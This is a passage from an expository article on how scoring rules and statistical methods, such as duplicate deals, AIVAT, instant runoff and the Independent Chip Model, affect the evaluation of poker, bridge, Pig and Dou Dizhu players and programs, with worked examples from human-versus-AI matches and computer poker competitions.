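For normally distributed payoffs, *f*(0) = 1/(σ√(2π)), and the efficiency is 2/π, or about 0.64, so counting wins takes 1.57 times as many results as averaging amounts. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Its *f*(0) is 1/(σ√2), so the efficiency is 2 and counting takes half as many results as averaging. Counting does better with heavy tails because a few huge pots can move the average a long way, but each adds only one win or loss to the count.

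Totals over long matches are close to normally distributed, so counting match wins is less efficient than averaging chips. Take an agent that wins 5 bb/100 with a standard deviation of 10 bb per hand. In a 10,000-hand match, it wins 500 bb on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000 bb, and finishes ahead 69% of the time. Its expected result reaches the 95% threshold after 154,000 hands if the organiser averages chips, and after about 262,000 if the organiser counts match wins.

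Payoffs from single hands have heavy tails and are often skewed too. When they are skewed, win rate and average payoff estimate different quantities. The bluffing agent from the previous section wins 1 chip in 70% of its games and loses 3 in the rest. About 24 games are enough to expect significant evidence that it wins more than half its games, but about 320 are needed for significant evidence that it loses chips on average.

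An organiser can show that two rules disagree about two agents only if each rule separates the agents by more than its own sampling error. That can take far more data than either leaderboard needs for a rough ranking. In the previous section, agent B won 8 bb/100 and the steadier agent A won 5, but A won more matches. It takes about 770,000 hands per agent to show that B has the higher expected payoff, but about 5.3 million (530 matches of 10,000 hands) to show that A wins more matches. With a million hands per agent, an organiser could establish the difference in expected payoff but would probably miss the difference in win rate.

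### Duplicate deals

Duplicate deals can reduce these numbers. If an agent's results on a hand and its replay have correlation ρ, their average has variance

σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

For two independent deals, ρ is zero. Swapping the cards usually makes it negative, because the agent's good cards go to its opponent in the replay. With ρ = −0.5, the variance is half what it is for independent deals, so the same precision takes half as many hands. In the match between the always-call and always-raise programs, ρ is −1. Each program's result on the second play cancels its result on the first, so a single duplicate pair gives the correct answer of zero.

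Real players gain less from replayed cards because, as Billings and Kan point out, once one player folds where the other continued, the rest of the hand is no longer comparable. People would also recognise a replayed hand, so organisers pair two people who play opposite sides of the same cards in different rooms. The combined score applies to the pair, and each person's own result still contains the luck of the cards. Three players can be seated in six orders, and Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) replayed the same cards in all six for *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*.

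Because the two plays of a deal are not independent, the organiser has to estimate the error from whole duplicate pairs. In the 2006 competition, Littman and Zinkevich split each 40,000-hand bankroll contest into twenty pairs of 1,000-hand matches and measured how much the pairs varied. The program Hyperborean beat BluffBot by 0.051 small bets per hand with a standard error of 0.017, a lead of three standard errors that is unlikely to be luck.

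### Polaris: session results and chip totals

The University of Alberta's limit poker program Polaris played two duplicate competitions against professionals. Each session had 500 hands per human partner, and the organisers added the partners' results together. They declared a draw if the difference was no more than 25 small bets. The table shows results in small bets, converted from the dollar results in the university's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* and *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition*.

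| Session | Humans' combined result (small bets) | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| 2007, session 1 | −7 | Draw |
| 2007, session 2 | −92.5 | Polaris |
| 2007, session 3 | +82 | Humans |
| 2007, session 4 | +57 | Humans |
| **2007 total** | **+39.5** | **Humans, 2 wins to 1** |
| 2008, remote 1 | +25.5 | Humans |
| 2008, remote 2 | −120 | Polaris |
| 2008, live 1 | −5 | Draw |
| 2008, live 2 | +50 | Humans |
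| 2008, live 3 | −56 | Polaris |
| 2008, live 4 | −89.5 | Polaris |
| **2008 total** | **−195** | **Polaris, 3 wins to 2** |

In both years, the side ahead on sessions was also ahead on chips, but the humans' chip lead in 2007 was narrow. If they had lost another 40 small bets in session 2, Polaris would have led on chips with no change in the session record. The University of Alberta called the humans' record "a little misleading", because one or two hands could account for the whole chip difference. Its researchers found no statistically significant difference in skill, and their later analysis suggested that Polaris might have made better decisions than the humans.

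The 2008 results also show how much luck the duplicate deals removed. In the third live session, Mark Newhouse won 251.5 small bets while his partner, IJay Palansky, lost 307.5 with the opposite cards. Across the competition, the typical size of an individual result (the root mean square) was 147 small bets. The typical combined result for two partners was 69, compared with the roughly 208 expected if their results had been independent.

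The typical combined result was about 69 in 2007 as well. If that figure is mostly luck, two equally good sides would finish more than 25 small bets apart in about 72% of sessions, so the draw rule was much too weak to work as a significance test. The humans' 2007 lead was only 0.3 standard errors, and Polaris's 2008 lead was 1.2. The session records also depended on the draw limit. With a limit of 60 small bets, 2007 would have ended with one win each, and 2008 with two wins for Polaris and none for the humans.

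### Claudico and the "statistical tie"

In 2015, Carnegie Mellon University's program Claudico played 80,000 hands of no-limit hold'em against four leading specialists, with a big blind of 100 chips. Duplicate deals paired Doug Polk with Jason Les, and Dong Kim with Bjorn Li. *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015) gives each player's result over 20,000 hands.

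| Player or pair | Chips won from Claudico | Expected payoff, estimated (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| Li | +529,033 | +26.5 |
| Kim | +70,491 | +3.5 |
| Li and Kim | +599,524 | +15.0 |
| Polk | +213,671 | +10.7 |
| Les | −80,482 | −4.0 |
| Polk and Les | +133,189 | +3.3 |
| All four | +732,713 | +9.2 |

Spice and Watts, writing for the university and the casino, called the match a statistical tie. Crowe (2015), in *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*, reports that Tuomas Sandholm, who led Claudico's development, supported this by noting that the humans' lead was less than half of one percent of the $170 million bet. Polk replied that he thought the humans had the edge.

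Sandholm's percentage is a poor measure of luck, because it would be the same after ten times as many hands at the same rate, when the lead would be overwhelming evidence. The relevant comparison is between the lead and its standard error. Ganzfried, who helped to build Claudico, reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (2015) that the result was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. If the test was two-sided, the standard error was between 4.7 and 5.6 bb/100. At the upper figure, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 2 bb/100 for the humans to a win of about 20. The sides could therefore have been equal, but the match gave no particular support to equality, and the best estimate was a large human lead. If the humans had kept winning at the same rate, the result would have reached the 95% level after at most 114,000 hands in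 total.

Counting winners gives much weaker evidence. Three of the four humans finished ahead, but if each result were a fair coin toss, at least three would finish ahead 31% of the time. Les's loss is also weak evidence about Les alone, since Polk held the opposite cards.

### AIVAT: removing luck from one play of the game

AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, adjusts the result of each hand for luck without replaying the hand. The evaluator must know how at least one player chooses its actions, which is possible when that player is a program. Before looking at the results, the evaluator also chooses a value function, which is a formula or program that estimates how many chips the agent will win from any point in a hand.

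AIVAT first adjusts for the cards. Suppose the last card completes the agent's hand one time in five. The value function gives +20 chips if it does and −4 if it doesn't, an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 4 = 0.8. AIVAT therefore adds 0.8 − 20 = −19.2 to the result if the card completes the hand, and 0.8 + 4 = +4.8 if it doesn't. An agent that completes its hand and wins 22 chips gets an adjusted score of 2.8.

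AIVAT then treats the agent's own random choices the same way. If the agent bluffs 30% of the time in some situation, the evaluator can compare the estimated value after the agent's actual choice with the average estimated value over the choices it might have made.

The remaining step deals with the agent's private cards. Bowling, Johanson and colleagues, in *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling*, developed the method behind it. The opponent cannot see these cards, so it would have acted identically if the agent had held others and bet the same way. AIVAT replaces the single chip result with an average over all those possible hands:

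base score = Σ π(*z*′)*v*(*z*′) / Σ π(*z*′).

Here each *z*′ is a version of the hand that differs only in the agent's private cards, *v*(*z*′) is the agent's payoff in that version, and π(*z*′) is the part of that version's probability that comes from the deal and the agent's known strategy. The full method also averages the adjustments for cards and actions over possible private cards, then adds them to the base score.

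The result is an unbiased estimate of expected payoff, meaning that its long-run average is the true value. Each adjustment is the average estimate minus the estimate for what happened, so the adjustments average zero whatever value estimates are used. In the example, the average is 0.2 × (−19.2) + 0.8 × 4.8 = 0. The base score is unbiased because the opponent's unknown probabilities are the same in every version and cancel out, leaving each version weighted by how often it occurs. A poor value function removes less luck and can add noise, but it cannot bias the long-run average towards any agent.

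In the no-limit program's match against itself, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 13 to 4 big blinds per hand, so the same precision required about a tenth as many hands. The GTO Wizard Benchmark of Provost and colleagues uses the method for this reason. In DeepStack's matches against professionals, AIVAT changed its estimated winnings only from 49.2 to 48.6 bb/100 but narrowed the 95% interval from ±22 to ±4. The AIVAT estimates favored DeepStack against all eleven professionals who finished their 3,000 hands, including three who had won chips from it.

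The adjustment can also change the sign of an overall result. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, discuss the poker program Pluribus, which played 10,000 hands at a table with five professionals. It lost 7 bb/100 in raw chips, with a standard error of 8.8, but its AIVAT estimate was a gain of 4.8 bb/100, with a standard error of 2.5. Both numbers estimate expected payoff, so the reversal comes from a difference in sampling error, not in scoring rules. Kim and Sandholm didn't have Pluribus's action probabilities, so they could adjust only for the cards. An established version of this card-only adjustment lowered the standard error only from 8.8 to 8.5.

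They also showed why the evaluator must fix the value function in advance. By fitting one to the Pluribus results, they made all 14 players appear to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other fitted functions, they could "prove" that any chosen player had won or lost.

### Applying AIVAT to match wins

To estimate the chance of winning a match with AIVAT, the evaluator scores the final result as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and uses a value function that estimates the probability of winning. The adjustments must cover the whole match, because one hand affects the position in the next.

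Burch and colleagues did this for 28 freezeouts, matches that continue until one player has all the chips. They used DeepStack's share of the chips as the value function. DeepStack won 14 and lost 14, so the raw estimate of its win rate was 0.5 ± 0.2. AIVAT gave 0.59 ± 0.018. Counting wins alone would take nearly 2,900 matches to reach that precision. For a match of fixed length, the value function would have to depend on the current lead *L* and the number of hands left, *n*. Between equal players, Φ(*L*/(σ√*n*)) would be a reasonable choice.

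Counting who is ahead on luck-adjusted chips doesn't measure the win rate. The agent that wins 69% of its 10,000-hand matches has a mean total half a standard deviation above zero. If AIVAT cuts the standard deviation by two-thirds, the agent will be ahead on adjusted chips in Φ(1.5), or 93%, of matches. Its chance of winning a match is still 69%, because the actual chips, luck included, decide who wins.

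## When the scoring rule changes how the game should be played

The comparisons so far have varied only how an organiser counts the results. But a player who knows the scoring rule can also choose moves that score well under it, and the move with the highest expected payoff is often not the one most likely to win.

### Pig: points per turn against games won

Pig is a dice game for two players. On each turn, a player rolls a die repeatedly and adds up the numbers until she chooses to hold or rolls a 1. If she holds, she banks the turn total, but if she rolls a 1, she banks nothing from that turn. The die then passes to the other player. The first player to bank 100 points wins.

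Suppose her turn total is *k*. Another roll loses *k* points one time in six, and otherwise adds 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. The expected change is

(2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 − *k*/6 = (20 − *k*)/6,

which is positive below 20 and negative above it. A player who wants the highest expected score from each turn should therefore hold at 20. This earns her 8.14 points a turn on average, according to Crocce and Mordecki (2018), in *A non-iterative algorithm for generalized Pig games*.

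The calculation ignores both players' banked scores, which matter a great deal for winning. Let P(*i*, *j*, *k*) be the chance that the player with the die wins when she has banked *i* points, her opponent has banked *j*, and her turn total is *k*. Her two options are worth

hold: 1 − P(*j*, *i* + *k*, 0)

roll: [1 − P(*j*, *i*, 0)]/6 + [P(*i*, *j*, *k* + 2) + … + P(*i*, *j*, *k* + 6)]/6.

P(*i*, *j*, *k*) is the larger of the two, or 1 if *i* + *k* is at least 100. The equations depend on each other because the die can go back and forth without either score changing. Todd Neller and Clifton Presser of Gettysburg College solved them by starting with guesses and recalculating until the numbers settled.

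Science News' *Playing Pig, Optimally* gives an example in which a player has banked 78, has a turn total of 20, and faces an opponent on 99. Rolling and holding give her the same expected points. If she holds, she has 98 and the die passes to her opponent. Each player then needs just one roll that isn't a 1, so the opponent, who rolls first, wins with probability 6/7, and she wins with probability 1/7, or 14%. If she rolls, she wins at once with probability 5/6, or 83%.

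When both scores are low, the winning policy stays close to holding at 20. A player should take more risks when behind and fewer when ahead. *Optimal minimax strategy in a dice game* (Crocce and Mordecki, 2009) found that, in a version played to 200 points, a player should never hold short of the target once her opponent has 187. The full policy is too intricate to memorise, so *Practical Play of the Dice Game Pig* (Neller and Presser, 2010) gives a simple approximation. If either player has at least 71, the player whose turn it is rolls until she wins. Otherwise, she holds at 21 plus an eighth of her opponent's lead.

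The optimal player wins 58.7% of games when she goes first and 52.2% when she goes second against an opponent who holds at 20, Science News reports. That averages to about 55.5%, so a player who maximises points per turn by holding at 20 loses about one more game in every eighteen than she would in an even match. Some of those extra losses come from ignoring her own distance to the target. In Crocce and Mordecki's 10 million simulated 200-point games, the optimal policy won only 52% against a policy that minimises the expected number of turns needed to finish, regardless of the opponent's score.

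They also solved a version in which the loser pays the winner the difference between 200 and the loser's score, so that players maximise margin. A player close to the target then keeps rolling even if her opponent is far behind, probably because each extra turn lets the opponent reduce the payment by about 8 points, although it hardly affects who wins.

In two-dice Pig, a double 1 wipes out the player's banked score. Zhu and Ma (2022), in *Deriving the Optimal Strategy for the Two Dice Pig Game*, tested every fixed threshold from 10 to 35 and found that the optimal policy won more than half its games against each of them, even going second. The best threshold was 23, which won 47.5%. Expected points per turn peak at a threshold of 19 or lower, so the fixed threshold that wins most often is higher than the one that scores most per turn.

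*Ten times eighteen* (2012) describes another dice game in which the highest-scoring strategy isn't the likeliest to win. A player who knows her opponent is using it can aim to finish a few points ahead in most games, no matter how heavily she loses the others. There may then be no best strategy, because strategies could beat one another in a cycle, as Efron's dice do.

### Bridge: one hand under three scoring rules

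Bridge players have long adjusted their play to the scoring. Two partnerships compete for 13 tricks, and one of them, the declaring side, undertakes to win a certain number. In a contract of 3NT (three no-trumps), that number is nine. The declaring side gets 40 points for the first trick above six and 30 for each one after that, as the Polish Bridge Union sets out in PZBS's *Law 77*. With a 300-point bonus for a contract of this size, nine tricks score 400 and ten score 430. Eight tricks score −50. (These figures apply when the side is "not vulnerable". Vulnerable sides have larger bonuses and penalties.)

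Suppose the declarer, who plays the hand for her side, has nine certain tricks. She can take them and score 400, or try a line of play that yields ten tricks on 80% of deals and only eight on the rest. The risky line averages

0.8 × 430 − 0.2 × 50 = 334 points,

which is 66 fewer than the safe line. Yet it beats the safe line on four deals out of five.

In duplicate bridge, several pairs play the same cards, and the organiser compares their scores. Under matchpoint scoring, a pair gets two units for every other pair it outscores and one for every tie, according to PZBS's *Methods of Scoring and Conditions of Contest*. American clubs give one point for each pair outscored and half a point for each tie. The margin has no effect, whether it is "10 points or 1,000 points", as the bridge teacher Richard Pavlicek puts it.

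Most major team championships use international matchpoints, or IMPs, as Bridge World's *Tournament Scoring and Reports* explains. Two teams play each deal at two tables, with each team holding the North–South cards at one and the East–West cards at the other. The organiser converts the difference between the two scores to IMPs on a fixed scale, where 20–40 points are worth 1 IMP and 430–490 are worth 10. If the declarer at the other table plays safe, the risky line gains 30 points, or 1 IMP, when it works. When it fails, it loses 450 points, or 10 IMPs. On average it yields

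0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 IMPs per deal.

| Scoring rule | Gain if the risk works | Loss if it fails | Average at 80% success | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total points | 30 | 450 | −66 | 93.8% |
| IMPs | 1 | 10 | −1.2 | 90.9% |
| Matchpoints, per rival pair in 3NT | 1 | 1 | +0.6 | 50% |

The matchpoint row applies whichever line the rival declarers choose. A successful risk gains one unit, turning a tie into a win against a declarer who plays safe and a loss into a tie against one who takes the same risk. A failed risk loses one unit against either kind of rival.

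The break-even success rate rises if some pairs never reached 3NT. Those pairs will usually have a modest positive score, which 400 and 430 both beat and −50 does not. If they make up a fraction *r* of the rivals, the break-even rate is (1 + *r*)/2, so with *r* at 40% the declarer needs a 70% chance. Bernard Magee Bridge's *Matchpoint Tactics* (2026) takes this into account. It recommends risking the contract for an extra trick if the chance is well over 50%, but only in a "normal" contract, one that most other pairs will also reach.

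IMPs fall between the other two rules. The possible loss is 15 times the possible gain in points, but only 10 times in IMPs. The ratio is lower still for smaller contracts. In an example by the bridge writer Amy Casanova, a declarer who is sure of 120 points considers a play that would score 150 if it worked and −50 if it failed. She would gain 1 IMP or lose 5, so the play must work 83% of the time to break even.

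The choice of scoring rule affects card play as well as the arithmetic. On one 3NT deal, the American Contract Bridge League (ACBL) advises a declarer at IMPs to let the opponents win the first two rounds of spades. This protects the contract if the spades split 5–3 with the five on her left. At matchpoints she has to weigh that protection against the overtricks (tricks beyond the contract) that other declarers may be making. Pavlicek draws the same contrast in *Proper Play Depends on Scoring*, between matchpoints and rubber bridge, the traditional form of the game, where overtricks are worth little.

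The scoring rule also affects how bridge programs should play. *The 14th Annual World Computer-Bridge Championship* (Levy, 2010) describes a deal on which Q-Plus Bridge had to win 12 tricks with spades as trumps. It played a line that would usually give up an overtrick but could save the contract if one opponent held four spades including the jack. One opponent did, although good defence could still beat the contract. Overtricks counted for little because the organisers used IMPs. In the first stage, they compressed the results further by converting each match's IMP total to victory points. A lead of up to 3 IMPs counted as a draw, and any lead above 100 earned the same maximum.

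### Poker: when chips and wins are the same objective

If every hand of a two-player freezeout is fair, each player's chance of winning the match equals her share of the chips. Suppose a player starts with *c* of the *T* chips on the table. Fair means that her expected gain on each hand is zero, whatever the stacks are at the time, so her expected stack is *c* after any number of hands. The stacks can't exceed *T* and the match is certain to end, so her expected stack at the end is also *c*. At that point she has either *T* chips or none, and therefore

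*T* × P(win) + 0 × P(lose) = *c*, which gives P(win) = *c*/*T*.

A player with 3,000 of 10,000 chips wins 30% of the time. A decision that gains her 500 chips on average raises her chance of winning by 5 percentage points, whatever the stack sizes. The play that maximises her expected chips therefore also maximises her chance of winning. For the same reason, Burch and colleagues could use DeepStack's share of the chips to estimate its chance of winning in their 28 freezeouts.

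Suppose a player in a match with a fixed number of hands is 5 chips behind before the last decision. She can fold and lose no more chips, or make a bet that gains 6 chips with probability 0.4 and loses 10 otherwise. The bet has an expected payoff of −3.6 chips, but it is her only chance of winning the match.

Skill also breaks the equality. If a player wins 51% of one-chip bets and starts with 50 of 100 chips, the standard gambler's-ruin formula gives

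P(win) = (1 − *r*^50)/(1 − *r*^100), with *r* = 0.49/0.51,

which is 88%. Now suppose her opponent offers to bet everything on a gamble that she will win 60% of the time. Accepting gains her 10 chips on average but cuts her chance of winning the match from 88% to 60%. The stronger player should refuse, because she does better by using her small edge many times.

In a multi-player tournament with a single prize, the argument for fair hands still applies, so each player's chance of winning is her chip share. Most tournaments also pay second place and below, and there a player's stack doesn't determine her expected prize so simply. Poker players estimate it with the Independent Chip Model (ICM). Kim (2025), in *Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model*, sets out its assumptions. If player *i* has a share *x*ᵢ of the chips, then

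P(*i* finishes first) = *x*ᵢ

P(*i* finishes second, given that *j* finishes first) = *x*ᵢ/(1 − *x*ⱼ),

and so on for lower places, each time leaving out the players already placed. The model ignores skill, seat position and the size of the blinds. Here is what it gives for three players competing for prizes of $60 and $40:

| Chip share | Chance of first place | Chance of second place | Expected prize |
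|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33.9% | $43.57 |
| 30% | 30% | 37.5% | $33.00 |
| 20% | 20% | 28.6% | $23.43 |

The leader has half the chips, but her expected prize is less than half the prize money, because even winning every chip would bring her only $60. Each additional chip is worth less than the one before, so a player should turn down some bets that would gain chips on average.

With the same prizes, three equal stacks are each worth $33.33. If two of the players bet everything on a coin toss, the loser gets nothing, and the winner has two-thirds of the chips and an expected prize of $53.33. Agreeing to the toss therefore lowers each bettor's expected prize to $26.67 and raises the third player's to $46.67. Each bettor would need a 62.5% chance of winning the toss to break even, compared with 50% if the tournament paid only the winner. Kim cites a general result by Gilbert that, under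 the ICM, a fair bet between two players lowers their expected prizes and raises everyone else's.

Kim tested the model on 2,500 end-of-day chip counts from real tournaments, covering 33,478 players. With the prizes in each event scaled to add up to 1, the model's mean squared error was 0.0043, compared with 0.0068 for a simple alternative that assigned the prizes in order of chip count. In the 1,504 cases with ten players or fewer, players in the top quarter by chips won 0.56% more of the prize pool than the model predicted, and those in the bottom quarter won 0.44% less. This may be partly because good players tend to build large stacks. Kim notes that the significance tests treat players in the same event as independent, although one player's prize comes at another's expense, so the evidence for these deviations is somewhat weaker than the published p-values suggest.

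Competitions for poker programs usually reset the stacks after every hand, so a program can lead their leaderboards without having learned when to turn down a profitable bet in a tournament.

### Training one program for points and another for wins

Dou Dizhu, a popular Chinese card game, provides a direct experiment. One player, the Landlord, plays against two Peasants, and the first player to run out of cards wins for their side. Four cards of the same rank form a bomb, which beats nearly every other combination and doubles the points at stake. Playing a bomb can help a player win, but it also means losing twice as many points if they are beaten.

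In *DouZero*, Zha, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained two versions of a program by having it play against itself. One version received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the other received the points won or lost. They measured both by winning percentage and by average point difference, which is a margin. Each pair of programs played 10,000 decks, playing each deck once from each side, and the table averages the two sides.

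| Opponent | Games won, trained on wins | Games won, trained on points | Points per game, trained on wins | Points per game, trained on points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaDou (earlier expert-level program) | **58.6%** | 52.5% | 0.15 | **0.26** |
| Network trained on human games | **65.9%** | 59.3% | 0.61 | **0.70** |
| RHCP-v2 (hand-written rules) | **75.7%** | 70.8% | 1.57 | **1.66** |
| RHCP (hand-written rules) | **76.4%** | 72.9% | 1.59 | **1.67** |
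| CQN (earlier learning program) | **81.0%** | 77.4% | 1.65 | **1.68** |
| RLCard (hand-written rules) | **88.9%** | 85.4% | 2.20 | **2.29** |
| Random play | **98.9%** | 98.5% | 2.73 | **3.04** |

Against all seven opponents, each version did better than the other on the measure it was trained on. When the two played each other, the version trained on points won only 43.8% of games but gained about 0.07 points per game, so its average win must have been at least 28% larger than its average loss. Zha and colleagues attribute the difference to bombs. The version trained on wins plays them freely, even in games it is going to lose, because doubling the stakes doesn't affect its win rate. The version trained on points is much more careful with them.

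The experiment has one version per objective, so chance differences between two training runs could explain some of the gaps. The agreement across opponents doesn't rule this out, because the same two versions played all of them. The advantage in points is also less certain than the advantage in wins. When the programs bid for the Landlord role and shared a table with DeltaDou and the network trained on human games, the version trained on wins won 58.0% of its games and the version trained on points won 53.5%. Their scores were almost level, at 0.315 and 0.323 points per game respectively. But the difference in how they play bombs is what one would expect from the two objectives.

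The scoring rule mattered much less in comparisons between other programs. Counting DouZero once, there were eight programs and 28 pairings, and in every pairing the program that won more games also won more points. The order reversed only between the two versions of DouZero, which were close in strength and had different objectives. A similar mismatch between objective and measure arises when organisers tell language models to maximise chips and then also rank them by wins.

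A strong program can also lead under a rule it wasn't trained for. Zha and colleagues submitted the version trained on wins to Botzone, an online platform that gives 2 points for a win plus small bonuses for playing certain card combinations. It ranked first among 344 programs in October 2020.

Later work on Dou Dizhu programs has kept both measures but has not repeated the comparison. *DouZero+* (2022), which adds a model of the opponents' cards or play to DouZero, trained only on points "for simplicity" and used the points version of DouZero as its baseline. *AlphaDou* (2024) improved the bidding, which decides who becomes Landlord and can raise the base stake from 1 point to 3. The researchers used DouZero to play the cards for both sides, so only the bidding differed. The new bidding won more games and more points in every test group, because a player who judges her hand better can gain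 on both measures.

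## Poker program tournaments scored in two ways

Most tournaments publish one ranking, so it is hard to tell how much the scoring rule affected who won. But the Annual Computer Poker Competition, which ran from 2006 to 2017 according to *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection*, used two rules for most of that time. Its organisers named winners under both total bankroll and instant runoff. They also published the result of each pairing, so anyone can rescore the events under other rules.

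### Why the organisers wanted two winners

In 2007, AAAI announced that it would judge programs on robustness, the ability to beat any opponent head-to-head, and on learning, the ability to win more money by exploiting weaker opponents. A program can be good at one and poor at the other.

Total bankroll scoring rewards exploitation. A program could win by taking a large amount from one competitor and losing to all the rest, as Rubin (2013) points out in *On the Construction, Maintenance and Analysis of Case-Based Strategies in Computer Poker*. Instant runoff is meant to prevent this by discarding winnings against the weakest programs.

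A program that beats every opponent always wins an instant runoff on chips, because its average is positive in every round, whichever opponents remain. The game is zero-sum, so the lowest average in each round is negative, and a different program is eliminated.

Rubin and the 2008 organisers give pairwise results for nine two-player events between 2008 and 2012. In all nine, the runoff winner had beaten every opponent. The total-bankroll winner had done so only in the 2012 limit event, the one event where the same program won under both rules.

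### 2008 no-limit: one program's exit reverses the order

The 2008 no-limit event had four entrants: Tartanian2 from Carnegie Mellon University, BluffBot from the hobbyist Teppo Salonen, Hyperborean08 from the University of Alberta, and a program from the University of Ballarat. Each pair played 100,000 hands. The table shows winnings in small bets per hand, from the *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary*.

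| Program | Against Tartanian2 | Against BluffBot | Against Hyperborean | Against Ballarat | Average, all opponents | Average without Ballarat | Last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2 | – | −0.611 | −0.625 | +5.371 | +1.378 | −0.618 | – |
| BluffBot | +0.611 | – | −0.109 | +2.566 | +1.023 | +0.251 | −0.109 |
| Hyperborean | +0.625 | +0.109 | – | +2.130 | +0.954 | +0.367 | +0.109 |
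| Ballarat | −5.371 | −2.566 | −2.130 | – | −3.355 | – | – |

With all four programs included, Tartanian2 is well ahead. It lost to both BluffBot and Hyperborean, but it won more than twice as much from Ballarat as either of them did. Ballarat has the lowest average and is eliminated.

Tartanian2 now has only its two losses left, so its average falls to (−0.611 − 0.625)/2 = −0.618 and it is eliminated next. Hyperborean, which was third a round earlier, leads with (0.625 + 0.109)/2 = 0.367, and BluffBot is second. Hyperborean wins the last round because it beat BluffBot by 0.109 small bets per hand, with a published error margin of 0.046.

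Removing Ballarat therefore completely reverses the order of the other three. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.2 across all four programs, and it is above −1 only because Ballarat comes last on both.

Total bankroll and instant runoff are two settings of a dial that an organiser could also leave somewhere in between. Suppose results against Ballarat count with weight *w*, and all other results with weight 1. The totals are

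Tartanian2: −1.236 + 5.371*w*

BluffBot: 0.502 + 2.566*w*

Hyperborean: 0.734 + 2.130*w*.

Hyperborean leads if the weight *w* is below 0.53, BluffBot if it is between 0.53 and 0.62, and Tartanian2 if it is above 0.62. The rules of poker don't determine *w*, but rating methods such as Nash averaging calculate such weights from the results.

### 2008 limit: first place with four losses

In that year's limit event, each pair of the nine programs played 60,000 hands. The organisers ranked the programs by chips and, separately, by an instant runoff on wins and losses. The last column below leaves out results against the two weakest programs, GUS and Dr. Sahbak.

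| Program | Small bets per hand | Wins–losses | Small bets per hand without the two weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS4-Beta | +0.201 | 4–4 | +0.033 |
| Hyperborean08-Online | +0.194 | 6–2 | +0.069 |
| Hyperborean08-Equilibrium | +0.181 | 8–0 | +0.067 |
| Ian Fellows | +0.163 | 6–2 | +0.050 |
| GGValuta | +0.159 | 6–2 | +0.054 |
| PokeMinnLimit2 | +0.145 | 3–5 | −0.142 |
| PokeMinnLimit1 | +0.054 | 2–6 | −0.131 |
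| GUS | −0.393 | 1–7 | – |
| Dr. Sahbak | −0.702 | 0–8 | – |

GS4-Beta, from Carnegie Mellon, came first by chips although it lost to all four programs directly below it. Hyperborean08-Equilibrium beat every other program but came third by chips. The rank correlation between the chip ranking and the ranking by matches won is 0.78, and most of the disagreement comes from GS4-Beta, which drops from first by chips to fifth by matches won.

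Four of the 36 pairings were closer than their error margins, so those wins mean very little. In one, Hyperborean08-Equilibrium beat Hyperborean08-Online by 0.002 small bets per hand, with an error margin of 0.014. That is a lead of 120 small bets over 60,000 hands, but it counted for as much as GS4-Beta's lead of nearly 43,000 over Dr. Sahbak. If it had gone the other way, both Hyperborean programs would have finished 7–1. The other three close pairings were among Hyperborean08-Online, Ian Fellows and GGValuta, the programs tied for second.

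Counting those four pairings as draws gives Hyperborean08-Equilibrium 7.5 points and GS4-Beta 4, so they stay first and fifth. GS4-Beta's four losses were all larger than their error margins. Its chip lead over Hyperborean08-Equilibrium was also larger than the error margin, but its lead over Hyperborean08-Online was not. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain why GS4-Beta won the most chips but ranked below the unbeaten Hyperborean08-Equilibrium on points.

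An instant runoff on chips, worked out from the same pairings, also puts Hyperborean08-Equilibrium first and GS4-Beta fifth, so the difference in rankings does not come from counting chips instead of wins. GS4-Beta's position changed because of how much the two weakest programs, GUS and Dr. Sahbak, counted. It won about 0.70 small bets per hand from each of them, while Hyperborean08-Equilibrium won 0.48 from GUS and 0.57 from Dr. Sahbak.

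### How much one weak opponent can be worth

The 2006 competition came close to a controlled experiment on the effect of the scoring rule. Monash University's program played in both of that year's tournaments. In each it faced BluffBot, a version of Hyperborean and one other program, and its results against BluffBot and Hyperborean hardly changed.

| Monash's opponent | Bankroll tournament (small bets per hand) | Series tournament (small bets per hand) |
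|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | −0.72 | −0.73 |
| BluffBot | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Third opponent | +1.17 (Teddy) | −0.65 (GS2) |
| Average | −0.03 | −0.64 |

Monash finished third in the bankroll tournament and last in the series tournament. Littman and Zinkevich's figures imply that it had to beat Teddy by more than 0.52 small bets per hand to avoid finishing last in the bankroll tournament too.

Teddy beat BluffBot by 0.19 small bets per hand, BluffBot beat Monash, and Monash beat Teddy. These results form a cycle in expected payoff, so Teddy was not simply the weakest player. All three were more than six standard errors from zero. The three programs tied for second behind Hyperborean by pairings won. The University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group's *AAAI Computer Poker Championship* (2006) gives Teddy's average as −0.46, which would also have made it the first program eliminated in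 an instant runoff.

Weak entrants had far larger effects in no-limit. A program that folds every hand loses at most the average of the two blinds, or 0.75 big blinds per hand. In the 2010 no-limit event, a program called c4tw lost 5.36 big blinds per hand, about seven times that amount. Carnegie Mellon's Tartanian4 won 8.67 big blinds per hand from c4tw and finished first by total bankroll. PokerBotSLO won 6.98 per hand from c4tw and finished second, although it lost to every other opponent.

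The 2011 no-limit event had two very weak programs, and the leader changed when each was removed. These averages are in big blinds per hand and use the versions that teams entered for total bankroll.

| Program | All opponents | Without POMPEIA | Also without player.kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky7 | **+1.57** | −0.09 | −0.44 |
| SartreNL | +1.30 | **+1.20** | +0.22 |
| Hyperborean | +1.13 | +0.94 | **+0.49** |
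| player.kappa | +1.03 | −2.33 | – |
| hugh | +0.97 | +0.25 | +0.13 |
| Rembrant | +0.46 | +0.04 | −0.40 |
| POMPEIA | −6.46 | – | – |

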